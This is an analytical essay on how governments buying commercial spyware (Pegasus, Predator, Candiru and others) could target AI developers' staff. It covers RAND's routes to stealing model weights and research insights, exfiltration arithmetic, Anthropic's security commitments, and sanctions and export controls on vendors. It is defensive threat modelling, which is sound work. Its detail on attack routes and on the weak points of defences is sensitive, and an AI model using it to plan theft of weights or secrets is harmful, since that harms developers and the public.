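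In 2025 Apple warned a developer, known by the pseudonym Jay Gibson, that an attacker had targeted his personal iPhone with government spyware (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025, *Apple alerts exploit developer that his iPhone was targeted with government spyware*). Until recently he had built hacking tools at Trenchant, the company Peter Williams stole from. AI researchers also have valuable technical knowledge, which could lead an attacker to target their phones.

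### How phone infections come to light

Most phone infections that become public are discovered after a threat notification. Apple calls its notifications "high-confidence alerts" but says it can never be absolutely certain. It does not explain what prompted a notification, because spyware companies could use the information to avoid detection.

Apple suggests that anyone who receives the warning contact Access Now, whose helpline is open around the clock. Specialists can examine the phone's logs and backups for traces of known spyware, as Citizen Lab did for the Serbian student whose phone had been infected with Pegasus. The specialists usually publish a case only if the victim agrees.

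The examination may come too late or find nothing. iVerify said that the delay between telling people about the crashes and getting data from their phones had limited its investigation. Apple also lets security researchers see much less of what is happening inside an iPhone than they can see on most other operating systems, and spyware may delete its own traces.

iVerify's method does not depend on a warning from Apple, because its software is already on the phone when something goes wrong. An AI developer could monitor its employees' phones in this way, but staff may not want their employer's software on a personal phone.

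### Apple's warnings in August 2026

In August 2026 Apple sent threat notifications to users in 110 countries. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) quotes the lab's John Scott-Railton, who called the scale and geographic spread of public posts about the warnings "pretty unprecedented". The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *In apparent spike, Apple alerts wave of users to mercenary spyware* reports that Access Now and iVerify both received many more requests for help than usual.

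The number of countries was not unusual. Apple had warned people in 100 countries in spring 2025, according to The Record's *Apple notifies victims in 100 countries of likely spyware targeting*, and it warned people in 99 countries in much the same way in autumn 2026. But more people seemed to come forward in August. Apple does not publish how many warnings it sends, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from more attacks or better detection. Apple also made the warnings more visible that month, which may have led more people to notice them and ask for help.

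Researchers may not find out who was responsible for an attack even after the target has been warned. Smalley (2026), in *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*, reports that Costin Raiu, who examined several cases from the autumn round of warnings, had found no signs of compromise in the logs that could identify the attacker.

Scott-Railton thinks that for every warning someone makes public, many more stay private. This is probably especially true of warnings to people at AI companies. Ragıp Soylu, a journalist in Turkey who received three warnings in 2026, called the latest a "badge of honour". A journalist can gain support by speaking out, and may want to alert sources. An AI researcher is more likely to tell the company's security team, which would have good reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could alarm investors and reveal to the attacker what the company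 knew. In general, companies do not have to disclose an infection on one employee's phone.

### How much the silence proves

Some kinds of attack are more likely than others to become public. Security companies such as Proofpoint scan their customers' email and can recognise malware that a hacking group has used before, but they don't see a zero-click attack on an employee's personal phone. A company may also be more willing to disclose an attack it blocked, as OpenAI did in 2024, than one that succeeded.

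Researchers can also rarely tell which customer used a purchased tool such as Pegasus. China may therefore appear in so many of the known cases partly because its hacking groups are easier to recognise.

The lack of a public case is still some evidence against a large or careless campaign targeting staff at the leading AI companies. Journalists and security researchers watch these companies closely, so such a campaign would probably have come out by now, as the Predator links on Twitter did. But a government could easily have used a zero-click attack to infect a few researchers' phones briefly without being noticed.

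## How far purchased access gets toward weights and research secrets

A government that infected a few AI researchers' phones without being detected would still be far from obtaining a model's weights. In the seven cases, buyers got very good access to people's devices and accounts, but no public evidence shows that any of them used it to reach the restricted servers where a company keeps its most valuable files.

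| Case | What clients paid for | What it reached | What clients had to supply | Furthest point documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | A complete phone-hacking system, which NSO kept working | Phones | A phone number, and people to interpret the data | Near-total access to a phone, with no action by its owner |
| Predator | A similar system that usually needs the target to open a link | Phones | Convincing messages, web domains and servers | The phone of a former Meta manager in Greece; links sent to members of the US Congress, with no confirmed infection |
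| Project Raven | Experienced foreign hackers, who also trained local staff | Mostly dissidents, journalists and activists | Managers, a list of targets and several years | Surveillance operations that Emirati staff could run themselves |
| Appin and BellTroX | Stolen emails and passwords | Email accounts and some computers | A name, sometimes with ideas for bait | As many as 66,000 emails from four people at Telenor |
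| Candiru, DSIRF and Memento Labs | Spyware for Windows | Office computers | Skilled operators, unless the vendor ran the attack | Infected computers at law firms and banks, and attempts to log in to email with stolen passwords |
| Coruna | An exploit kit, though only its first known user was a vendor's customer | Out-of-date iPhones | Spyware, servers and websites to carry the attack | Software that searched phones for access to cryptocurrency wallets |
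| Suspected attacks on people at an AI company | Unknown, and possibly nothing | iPhones | Unknown | Rare crashes and, on one phone, emptied folders; Apple says there was no attack |

The products that took the least skill to use gave access only to one person's phone or mailbox. To go further, a government needed skilled people, such as the Americans who worked for the UAE or the operators Candiru's customers had to find themselves.

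Seniority and caution don't seem to protect people much. Popa's *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (2026) reports that a member of the European Parliament's spyware committee was hacked with Pegasus while the committee was investigating it. A politician investigating spyware has more reason to expect an attack than most AI researchers do. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Pegasus was also used in 2026 against Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade.

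Some attacks probably went further than the public record shows. Many national security experts told RAND (2024) that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of from highly resourced states had never become public. Purchased tools may be discovered more often, because many customers use the same ones and a mistake by any customer can expose them.

### RAND's routes to weights and insights

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might steal weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list to the theft of algorithmic insights with the help of 20 experts, and their version has 44. Both lists use the same nine categories. The right-hand column below compares these categories with what sellers supplied or offered in the seven cases.

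| Kind of route | To weights | To insights | What the market supplied or offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code without permission | 4 | 3 | Exploits, including zero-days |
| Using stolen or exposed logins | 4 | 3 | Phishing, and spyware that collects passwords |
| Defeating the access controls themselves | 4 | 2 | Nothing documented |
| Finding a less protected copy or way in | 3 | 2 | Break-ins to personal mailboxes |
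| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | 5 | Nothing documented |
| Surveillance and unusual access to networks | 3 | 9 | Phones turned into microphones, and equipment that attacks nearby phones |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 | Nothing documented |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | 4 | Break-ins to email accounts at law firms |
| Recruiting, pressuring or planting people | 5 | 7 | Private information that could help with blackmail or recruitment |

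The first four categories, which cover most of what people usually mean by hacking, contain 15 of the 38 routes to weights but only 10 of the 44 routes to insights. Surveillance, physical access and the use of people account for 15 routes to weights and 25 to insights. These counts measure how varied the routes are, not how likely each is to work, and the two lists divide some routes differently.

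A purchase usually gives the buyer a foothold, such as a password or control of one device. The same vendor usually doesn't sell planted employees or tampered hardware. A government's own agents could attempt either, but they would be working abroad, without the police powers they have at home. RAND warns that a developer is much harder to protect if it is based in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil.

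Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the routes are individual techniques and a real attacker would normally have to combine several. RAND's 2024 scoring reflected this. The experts were not to count running code on a random company device with no useful permissions as a success, because it brought the attacker no closer to the weights. Infecting a personal phone would often not count either, for the same reason.

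The same phone could be enough to obtain research insights. One of the 44 routes is surveillance through a device that happens to be near the work, such as an employee's phone or a meeting room's conference system. The attacker can listen while researchers discuss their results, without copying any files. Commercial phone spyware is very well suited to this.

A government with someone in San Francisco might also learn a good deal without buying anything. The workshop experts thought even an amateur could obtain insights in several ways, including by exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about people giving information away, for instance to a friendly stranger who asks the right questions at a conference. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers obtained sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking at screens and desks.

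Only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research, while three specialised in human intelligence and most of the others in various security fields. They were well placed to judge whether a spy could overhear a conversation, but perhaps less able to judge how often a single conversation would contain something useful to another developer.

### Nine days or four milliseconds

Weights are also far larger than research insights. An attacker sending out stolen data at 20 megabits a second would need about nine days for two terabytes of weights, but four milliseconds for a 10-kilobyte research note. An hour of speech, compressed to 16 kilobits a second, would take about three seconds.

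Defenders have those nine days to notice only if they limit how fast data can leave. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the same two terabytes would take less than half an hour. An insider with a portable drive, like Peter Williams at Trenchant, could avoid the network entirely.

An attacker couldn't take weights from a phone at any transfer speed, because weights aren't stored on phones. But a phone could help the attacker prepare. Its messages might reveal who manages the servers, and if the company lets staff approve logins on their phones, the attacker might be able to approve one too. The attacker would then have to get into the company's systems, find the weights and copy them without being stopped.

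An attacker seeking research insights may already have them. Experts at the RAND workshop noted that someone can explain a useful insight in a 30-minute call, and that knowing what doesn't work is also valuable. A message saying that a month-long experiment failed could save a competing team a month of work, though a police analyst might see no value in it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the core techniques before they were published could have used them to make every later model much more useful, though the techniques alone would not have provided a working model.

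Many stolen insights would be worth far less. Some lose their value within weeks, because other researchers find the same thing or something better. A government that takes six months to recognise an important message may find that the method has already been published. An insight that consists of tens of thousands of lines of code is also unlikely to be on a phone, although a conversation about it might reveal the main idea.

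A buyer of phone spyware would therefore probably get only fragments of a developer's research and might need many of them, but each would be easy to take.

### Whether a purchase turns OC3 into OC4

On RAND's scale, an OC3 attacker is roughly ten experienced professionals, and an OC4 attacker is roughly 100 people with the resources of a state. RAND's experts thought eight of the 38 routes to weights were probably beyond anyone below OC4. If buying tools moved a mid-tier state from OC3 to OC4, developers would need a different standard of defence against it.

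There is a good argument that it does. RAND lists access to zero-days "at scale" separately from finding them one at a time. A Pegasus customer has something close to at-scale access for phones, because NSO replaces exploits that stop working. A government can also buy exploits for other software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the price of a zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the platform. They also cite a 2017 RAND study in which the average zero-day stayed publicly unknown for 6.9 years after an exploit developer found it. An exploit that dozens of customers use would probably not last nearly as long.

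The buyer already has some of the other capabilities on RAND's list, including legal cover and the power to intercept communications at home. AI models can now write many of the exploits that once required a specialist team. According to RAND, many foreign intelligence agencies already mount OC4 operations, so some mid-tier states may not need to buy capabilities to reach that level.

The argument against is that the 100 people RAND describes do much more than find exploits. Some recruit sources or break into buildings, and all of them can spend a year on one target. NSO's engineers work on iPhones and Android phones, and a customer can't redirect them to study an AI developer's network layout. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and another $2.6 billion for training. A Pegasus licence with foreign targets cost $8 million or $9 million,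 which buys one very good product but not the organisation that a large state has built around its tools.

Each argument is right about a different kind of theft. An attack on a researcher's phone with current zero-click spyware is about as good as many OC4 agencies could manage, and it is enough if the secret is on the phone. To steal weights, a government that bought the spyware would have to do the rest of the work with its own people, who might be no better than a good criminal gang. A purchase can therefore give a buyer OC4 capability against research secrets while leaving it at OC3 against weights. A government that also hired experienced operators, as the UAE did, could narrow that gap, though it would take years.

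### Many buyers with a small chance each

RAND's scores are for the chance that a single operation succeeds. With many attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 governments each make one attempt to steal from a developer, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance that at least one succeeds. With five governments that chance would be about 10%, and with 50 it would be about 64%.

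Together, these governments would be as dangerous as a single attacker with a one-in-three chance of success, though a security team that looked at each one separately might dismiss them all. This combined risk is perhaps the strongest reason for a developer to care about the spyware market, even if no individual customer is very skilled.

The 20 serious attempts and the 2% figure are both assumptions, and nobody knows the real numbers. Twenty may be far too many, since there is no public record of any attempt by a mid-tier buyer. RAND's scores wouldn't supply a better figure than 2%, because RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company with only basic security.

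The attempts would not be independent either. Governments buy from the same vendors, and vendors sometimes buy the same exploits from the same brokers. For example, all 20 governments might use the same exploit, which has a 10% chance of working on the developer's devices. If it works, each government has a 20% chance of completing the theft; otherwise, they all fail. Each government's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 10%.

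The developer would then face fewer incidents, but about four of the 20 governments would succeed when the shared exploit worked. The number of thefts averages 0.4 in both examples. The developer is much better off with the shared exploit if the first theft does most of the damage, for instance because the thief sells the weights or posts them online, but only slightly better off if each new thief adds to the harm.

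Shared tools can also put several AI developers at risk at once, because an exploit that works on one company's iPhones probably works on its competitors' too. But one fix from Apple can stop every customer who relies on that exploit, which would not happen if 20 governments had each found their own way in.

One attack can also affect later ones, because the developer may improve its security after a failed attempt, and a thief may sell passwords stolen in a successful one.

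### Whom Anthropic has said it defends against

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. In the May 2025 version, models above certain danger thresholds were subject to the "ASL-3 Security Standard", which required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

Those attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that used only broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded states that targeted it, for example with new attack chains or by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that had state-level resources or state backing and could develop new attack chains using zero-days.

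A mid-tier government that bought spyware to attack Anthropic would therefore have been outside the standard, just as China would. The exclusion meant that the company was not promising to be highly protected against such a government. It still had some defense, since many measures that stop criminals also slow down a state.

Anthropic reasoned that having the model would not make the excluded groups much more dangerous, and said further testing should confirm this. That is easier to believe of a state with advanced weapons programmes than of one that has to hire hackers. Anthropic seems to have recognised the difference. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says such models would require stronger safeguards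 than ASL-3.

The May 2025 version also narrowed the promise about insiders. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded any insider compromised by a state, and any "sophisticated" insider, meaning someone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights. A government might use phone spyware to find such a person and something to blackmail them with.

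Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 protections still apply to the company's models, and its security must now cover insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including chief executives, and refers to RAND's Security Level 4, which is designed to stop most OC4 operations.

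A recommendation to the industry is weaker than a promise by one company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. That worry is reasonable for measures that slow research. But attackers can choose the least protected developer, so a government that couldn't get into Anthropic might still find a similar model elsewhere.

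### Keeping out all but the strongest states

Few people expect a company alone to stop the top-priority operations of the strongest states. A more modest aim is to keep out everyone else. Purchased tools make this harder because they let attackers carry out more advanced attacks than they could develop themselves.

Anthropic's 2025 list of attackers it meant to stop excluded non-state groups that could *develop* new attack chains with zero-days, of which it counted about ten. But a group that can't develop such a chain may be able to buy one or hire someone who has one. DSIRF, whose Subzero spyware used Windows zero-days, advertised its services to multinational companies. Corporate espionage teams were on Anthropic's list, and with a supplier like DSIRF, such a team could have used the kind of attack that Anthropic associated with the groups it excluded.

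The figure of ten may also be too low if it was meant to include spyware vendors. The Atlantic Council has identified 49 of them, though many have probably never developed a zero-day chain, and those that have developed one mostly attack phones.

The modest aim still looks achievable for weights. A purchased exploit may get an attacker onto an engineer's laptop, but a developer can design its systems on the assumption that some laptops will be infected. The aim looks much harder to achieve for research secrets, because the people who need to know them carry phones, and a vendor's best product works on phones.

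### Protecting weights when a laptop is infected

Anthropic reports that its ASL-3 protections include limits on outgoing data, control over which software runs on employees' devices, and a requirement that two people authorise sensitive actions. It describes the security measures as protection against non-state attackers, but they would also hinder a government that relied on purchased tools.

The limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the weights. Anthropic's systems can block outgoing data if they detect an unusual amount of it. In a post about the measures, Anthropic says it expects the limits will eventually be low enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems. At one megabit a second, sending two terabytes would take about six months. A research note would take less than a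 tenth of a second at that rate, so the limits would not protect it.

Requiring a second person's approval limits what spyware on one laptop can do. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to remove permanent, high-level access to the weights. An employee would get temporary access only after giving a reason, responding to a prompt on a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. Spyware on one engineer's laptop could wait for a genuine request and try to misuse it, but it couldn't approve a new request by itself.

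Shared tools weaken this protection. If an attacker has an independent 2% chance of compromising each of two employees, the chance of compromising both is 0.04%. But both employees probably use the same kind of laptop and the same browser, so the same exploit could work on both. If an exploit has a 10% chance of working on the company's devices, and a working exploit gives the attacker a 20% chance with each person, the chance of compromising each employee is still 2%, but the chance of compromising both is 0.4%, ten times higher. A developer could reduce this risk by having the second person approve requests on a different kind of device.

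Anthropic also planned to let only approved software run on employees' computers. This would stop spyware that installs itself as an ordinary program. It would be less effective against code that runs inside an approved program, as a browser exploit does at first, or against spyware like Subzero, whose main component stayed in memory.

Another planned measure was to set up fake model weights and watch for anyone who opened them. This should work well against a buyer with good exploits but little experience of company networks, because such an attacker would have to search for the weights and might not recognise a trap. A decoy can also expose an attacker without the defender knowing which exploit they used.

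These measures take a lot of staff. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

### Protecting insights when a phone is infected

Installing updates promptly and using Lockdown Mode are still the simplest defences against phone spyware, although updates can't stop a zero-day. An employer can enforce updates by blocking out-of-date devices from connecting, as Anthropic planned to do.

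A developer therefore also has to limit what an infected phone can reveal. RAND's five security levels for insights correspond to the five levels of attacker. At the second level, staff don't send sensitive research over text messages or unmanaged messaging apps, and managers share it only with people who need it. At the third, researchers can't use their own devices for AI research, and the company locks down or forbids email on phones. At the fourth, they can't bring outside devices into secure research areas.

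The last of these rules is the most direct defense against a phone being used as a microphone, since it keeps the phone in a locker outside the meeting. But it belongs to a level that also includes networks with no outside connection, strict rules on international travel, and remote work only from approved locations. A company could adopt the phone rule on its own, at least for its most sensitive meetings, but it would still have to trust people not to continue the discussion elsewhere with their phones nearby.

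Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentalisation the central principle of protecting insights. It means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them, which limits the damage from any one infected phone, whatever exploit the attacker used. A government that infected the phone of someone working on training data might learn nothing about the model's architecture, and would have to find someone who knew it and infect their phone too.

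This is also where security most directly conflicts with research, because good ideas often come from combining work on different problems. The experts at RAND's workshop mostly agreed that strong measures were effective and costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the lost productivity.

RAND says a developer might reasonably choose the fourth security level for its weights and only the second for its insights if it thinks the weights are more likely to be a target. That choice would leave the insights poorly protected against a mid-tier buyer, because the second level is meant to stop a lone professional hacker, and a government with a zero-click phone exploit is far more capable.

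## Whether laws and vendors' own rules restrain buyers

A government that can afford a zero-click exploit still has to find someone who will sell it one and allow its use against an American company. Most laws on this trade apply to sellers. They can make a vendor poorer or more cautious, but they rarely stop a government from looking elsewhere. An American AI developer probably gets more protection from vendors wanting to stay on good terms with Washington than from these laws, but only some vendors want that.

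### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in November 2021 and added Intellexa in July 2023. Anyone supplying NSO or Candiru with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence. According to the department's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), there are no exceptions, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal.

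The list restricts what a vendor can buy, so NSO can still license Pegasus to any government Israel approves. But the listing hurt NSO badly, and by 2023 the company was close to bankruptcy, according to *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023). NSO's lobbying also suggests that it is eager to get off the list. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) counts at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024, more than the standard price of a European Pegasus licence.

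NSO kept developing Pegasus despite all this. Its research spending rose between 2023 and 2024, and a customer infected the Serbian student's iPhone about four years after the listing.

The Commerce Department can also list companies that trade in hacking tools without selling a finished spyware product. In 2021 it added Positive Technologies, a Russian company, and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy, from Singapore, for trafficking in tools used to break into computers. Losing access to American suppliers may have little effect on a broker that sells code and is paid in cryptocurrency.

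### Financial sanctions and visa bans

Financial sanctions are harsher. The US Treasury freezes a sanctioned person's American assets and forbids Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks often turn sanctioned customers away too, because they don't want to lose access to dollars.

In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, the corporate specialist Sara Hamou, and five companies. That September it sanctioned five more people and the Aliada Group, a British Virgin Islands company it accused of enabling tens of millions of dollars in transactions, according to the journalists' network ICIJ.

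US officials said in September that Intellexa had kept selling after the March sanctions. Researchers had just found signs of likely new customers, including in Angola and Madagascar. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* reports that Predator use seemed to slow in 2025. The slowdown may be a delayed effect of the sanctions, but Intellexa had also changed how it named its web domains, which could have hidden some of its activity.

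On December 30, 2025, the Treasury lifted sanctions on Hamou and two others, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz. It said each had taken steps to separate from Intellexa, according to Reuters' Raphael Satter. A Greek court convicted one of the three in February 2026 over Predator abuses, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). The Treasury's decision did not cover Dilian or the sanctioned companies.

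Lifting sanctions on people who have really left a vendor can be sensible, because it gives their former colleagues a reason to leave too. But the Treasury has not published the evidence that these three have left.

The Biden administration also restricted visas for people linked to spyware. A visa ban matters to an executive who wants to raise money in New York, but probably not to an intelligence officer with no plans to visit the United States. The Intellexa sanctions have the same weakness, since they punish the people who sold Predator and not the governments that used it.

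### The 2023 order on federal purchases

In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which limits the US government's own use of commercial spyware. Its main rule, quoted in a letter from three Democratic members of Congress (Lee, Brown and Ansari, 2025), bars agencies from making operational use of spyware that poses "significant counterintelligence or security risks" to the government, or significant risks of improper use by foreigners.

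The order affects foreign buyers indirectly. A vendor that lets other customers misuse its product may lose the chance to sell to the US government, which could be a very valuable customer. If a customer used a vendor's spyware to steal from an American AI developer, that vendor would have trouble passing the order's test.

The order still lets agencies buy commercial spyware if they decide the risks are not significant, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games*. The order also doesn't address spyware the government makes itself, or mention purchases by state and local police.

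The best-known test of the order involves Paragon, an Israeli-founded company whose spyware, Graphite, can infect a phone without the user clicking anything. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary in September 2024. The Biden administration paused the contract the next month to check whether it complied with the order. Late that year, the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners reportedly bought Paragon to merge it with REDLattice, a cybersecurity company the firm controlled.

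ICE revived the contract in August 2025. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at EFF, called this an "end run" around the order, which he described as a ban on foreign-controlled spyware. The government closed out the contract on January 20, 2026. In May the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

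But ICE does use some commercial spyware. Todd Lyons, then its acting director, told lawmakers in April 2026 that he had approved a tool for investigating foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers. He did not name the tool, but said he had certified that its use complied with the order. DHS would not tell NPR whether ICE could still get Paragon's tools through another company.

Congress has had trouble checking that certification. Senator Gary Peters asked ICE for its compliance documents in a letter published in July by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee's staff had been requesting information since December 2025 without getting a substantive reply.

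The White House reportedly does not plan to rescind the order, but any president could. Access Now wants Congress to write it into law. For now, a vendor has to persuade an agency that its product is safe enough, and the agency may not have to explain that decision to anyone outside the government.

### Export licences in Israel and the EU

A government can block a spyware sale by refusing an export licence. Israel must approve exports of Pegasus, and its decisions matter more than any other country's. Feldstein and Kot found that 74 governments had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from seized phones, and that 56 of them had dealt with companies based in Israel or connected to it.

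Israel would almost certainly refuse to license a sale intended for an attack on a leading American company, because the United States is its most important ally. But a customer would say it wanted to catch terrorists or drug traffickers, and might choose an AI researcher as a target years after Israel approved the sale. Panagiotopoulos cites Natalia Krapiva of Access Now as saying that Israel has at various times approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda.

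EU countries share export rules, but each issues its own licences, so vendors can set up where enforcement is weak. NSO opened subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus, and Intellexa had companies in Cyprus, Greece and Malta.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France lead the Pall Mall Process, which aims to get governments and companies to agree on the responsible use of commercial hacking tools. It produced a voluntary code of practice for governments in 2025. Voluntary guidelines for the industry followed in November 2026 with American support, but human rights groups said they fell short (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

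NSO has used the Pall Mall Process to improve its image. It says its safeguards closely match the Pall Mall principles, and its latest transparency report mentions taking part in the process. French and British officials replied that they had never invited NSO, and that anyone could respond to their public consultation.

A voluntary code won't restrain a government that has already decided to steal from an AI developer and hide the theft. Amirfar argues in *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (2026) that states should work towards binding, enforceable rules. The voluntary guidelines could still influence vendors if the governments behind them bought only from companies that followed them.

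### Closures and new names

Pressure has put some vendors out of business. Germany's FinFisher had shut down by March 2022, after police raids and a criminal investigation. Hacking Team also declined sharply, though mainly because someone stole and published 400 gigabytes of its data in 2015.

Feldstein and Kot describe governments moving from FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO, Cytrox and Candiru. Some countries use several products. Egyptian operators, for example, hacked the opposition politician Ayman Nour's phone with Pegasus and Predator at the same time.

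Vendors can continue under another name. Hacking Team became Memento Labs, and Candiru became Saito Tech. Candiru also paid a Washington law firm between 2021 and 2024 to seek its removal from the US Entity List, according to Tech Policy Press. The later sale of its assets to an American investment firm had much the same effect as removal. Resellers can also hide a vendor's role in a sale.

The restraints have clearly hurt individual companies, but there is little sign that they have reduced the number of buyers. A customer whose vendor closes probably loses some time and money buying and learning a new system. That delay could help an AI developer whose research secrets lose their value within months, but it would matter much less to a government willing to wait for a later model.

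### American owners and customers

NSO has tried to return to the American market through new owners. In autumn 2025 it said a group of American investors had acquired it. The Hollywood producer Robert Simonds led the group, according to Kabri's *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*. In November NSO appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, as chairman. Yaron Shohat, the chief executive who had testified in the WhatsApp case, stepped down in early 2026.

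Friedman wants to end NSO's blacklisting and sell to American police. In May 2026 NSO was still on the Entity List, and Michigan Public described the status of its sale as unclear. Formal removal requires review by several government departments. Panagiotopoulos thinks American ownership could make the listing redundant, because the list applies only to foreign companies. New shareholders alone probably wouldn't be enough if the listed Israeli company still did the work, but moving its staff and code to an American company might be.

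There is a reasonable case for letting this happen. An American owner is easier to sue or prosecute, and a federal agency could make blocking attacks on American companies a condition of a vendor's contract. NSO has told a court that it is "reasonably foreseeable" that a US agency will use Pegasus. A company hoping for that business has much to lose by helping someone steal from a leading American firm.

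Critics think the United States is giving up a threat that worked. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment sees "erosion" in its position, and Krapiva said hasty delistings could lead bad actors to believe that attacking Americans has few consequences. If a vendor can spend a few years on the blacklist and then return with new investors and a well-connected chairman, its competitors will take the next listing less seriously.

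American ownership hasn't made Paragon very open, either. Its owner stopped responding to Senator Ron Wyden's staff, who had spent weeks trying to arrange a briefing. American ownership also doesn't stop tools from leaking, as the theft from Trenchant showed.

The US government may soon give hacking companies more work. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of August 12, 2026 directed the creation of a private-sector hacking programme. The programme would give more companies a reason to please Washington, but it would also give more people access to valuable exploits.

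American leverage over vendors is more likely to protect AI developers than most victims of spyware. A vendor can please Washington by protecting American companies while still selling to governments that spy on their critics. NSO was courting the Trump administration when a customer infected the Serbian student's phone. Later confirmed and suspected targets in Serbia included a prosecutor who had investigated a Trump-linked property development (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*).

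### When a vendor would refuse

Suppose a government with a Pegasus licence for foreign phones wanted to infect an AI researcher's phone. At European prices, NSO would have received less than $10 million for the licence. If security researchers discovered the attack, NSO could lose its American investors and its chance of leaving the blacklist. NSO would probably take most of the blame, because security researchers can rarely identify its customers.

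NSO would therefore have good reason to refuse if it knew about the attack. It says it doesn't know whom its customers target, and that it ends contracts when it learns of abuse. But on December 2, 2026, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, wrote that NSO "had full access" to what Poland's previous government had collected with Pegasus. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) quotes no evidence from Tusk for this, and his political rivals ran the previous government.

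Amnesty International made a narrower claim to Starks, based on NSO's internal documents, that NSO monitors its customers' systems and runs the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus. NSO could then block an attack on a particular phone number.

A phone number doesn't show where its owner works, so NSO could protect an AI researcher with an Indian or British number only if it knew who the researcher was. A developer could give vendors a list of its employees' numbers, but that list would be useful to anyone planning an attack.

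A leaked list of phone numbers that NSO's customers had selected included those of at least 65 business executives, though being on the list doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

Vendors sometimes drop customers. Paragon said in June 2025 that it had ended its contract with Italian intelligence agencies after Italy declined its help in finding out whether its Graphite spyware had been used against a journalist. By then WhatsApp had already reported about 90 targets in various countries. Ending a contract this late would do little to protect an AI developer, because the customer would already have the developer's research.

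A vendor in financial trouble may also be less willing to refuse a buyer. NSO's parent company had so little cash in 2024 that one more licence could have kept it going for a while. The threat of losing the American market works best on a vendor that still hopes to enter it. This is a reason to offer blacklisted companies a way back if they change their behaviour first.

### Sellers with less to lose

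Other sellers have much weaker reasons to protect an American company, or couldn't stop the attack if they wanted to.

| Seller | What it could lose in the United States | Could it stop an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| NSO | Investors, future police customers and a way off the blacklist | Probably, if it recognised the target |
| Paragon | Its American owner's goodwill and possible federal contracts | It can cut off a customer, but may learn of the attack too late |
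| Intellexa | Much less, because it is already under sanctions | Sometimes, since staff have connected to customers' systems |
| Indian hack-for-hire firms | American software and cloud services, if the Commerce Department lists them | Yes, because their own staff do the hacking |
| Operation Zero | Almost nothing | No, once it has handed over the exploit |
| Foreign hackers on a government's payroll | Their freedom, if their home country prosecutes them | They can refuse, unless local staff hide the target from them |

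The Treasury's delistings may give people at Intellexa some hope of starting over, but the company has already kept selling under sanctions. Buyers of a second-hand kit like Coruna may have no vendor to object to how they use it.

A government that NSO turned away could go to any of these other sellers, but it would usually get a worse product or have to do more of the work. Intellexa's spyware usually needs the target to open a link, security keys can block much of the Indian firms' phishing, and Operation Zero's customers have to supply nearly everything except the exploit. NSO's refusal would matter most to a government that could afford Pegasus but had nobody who could build the other parts of a spyware system around an exploit.
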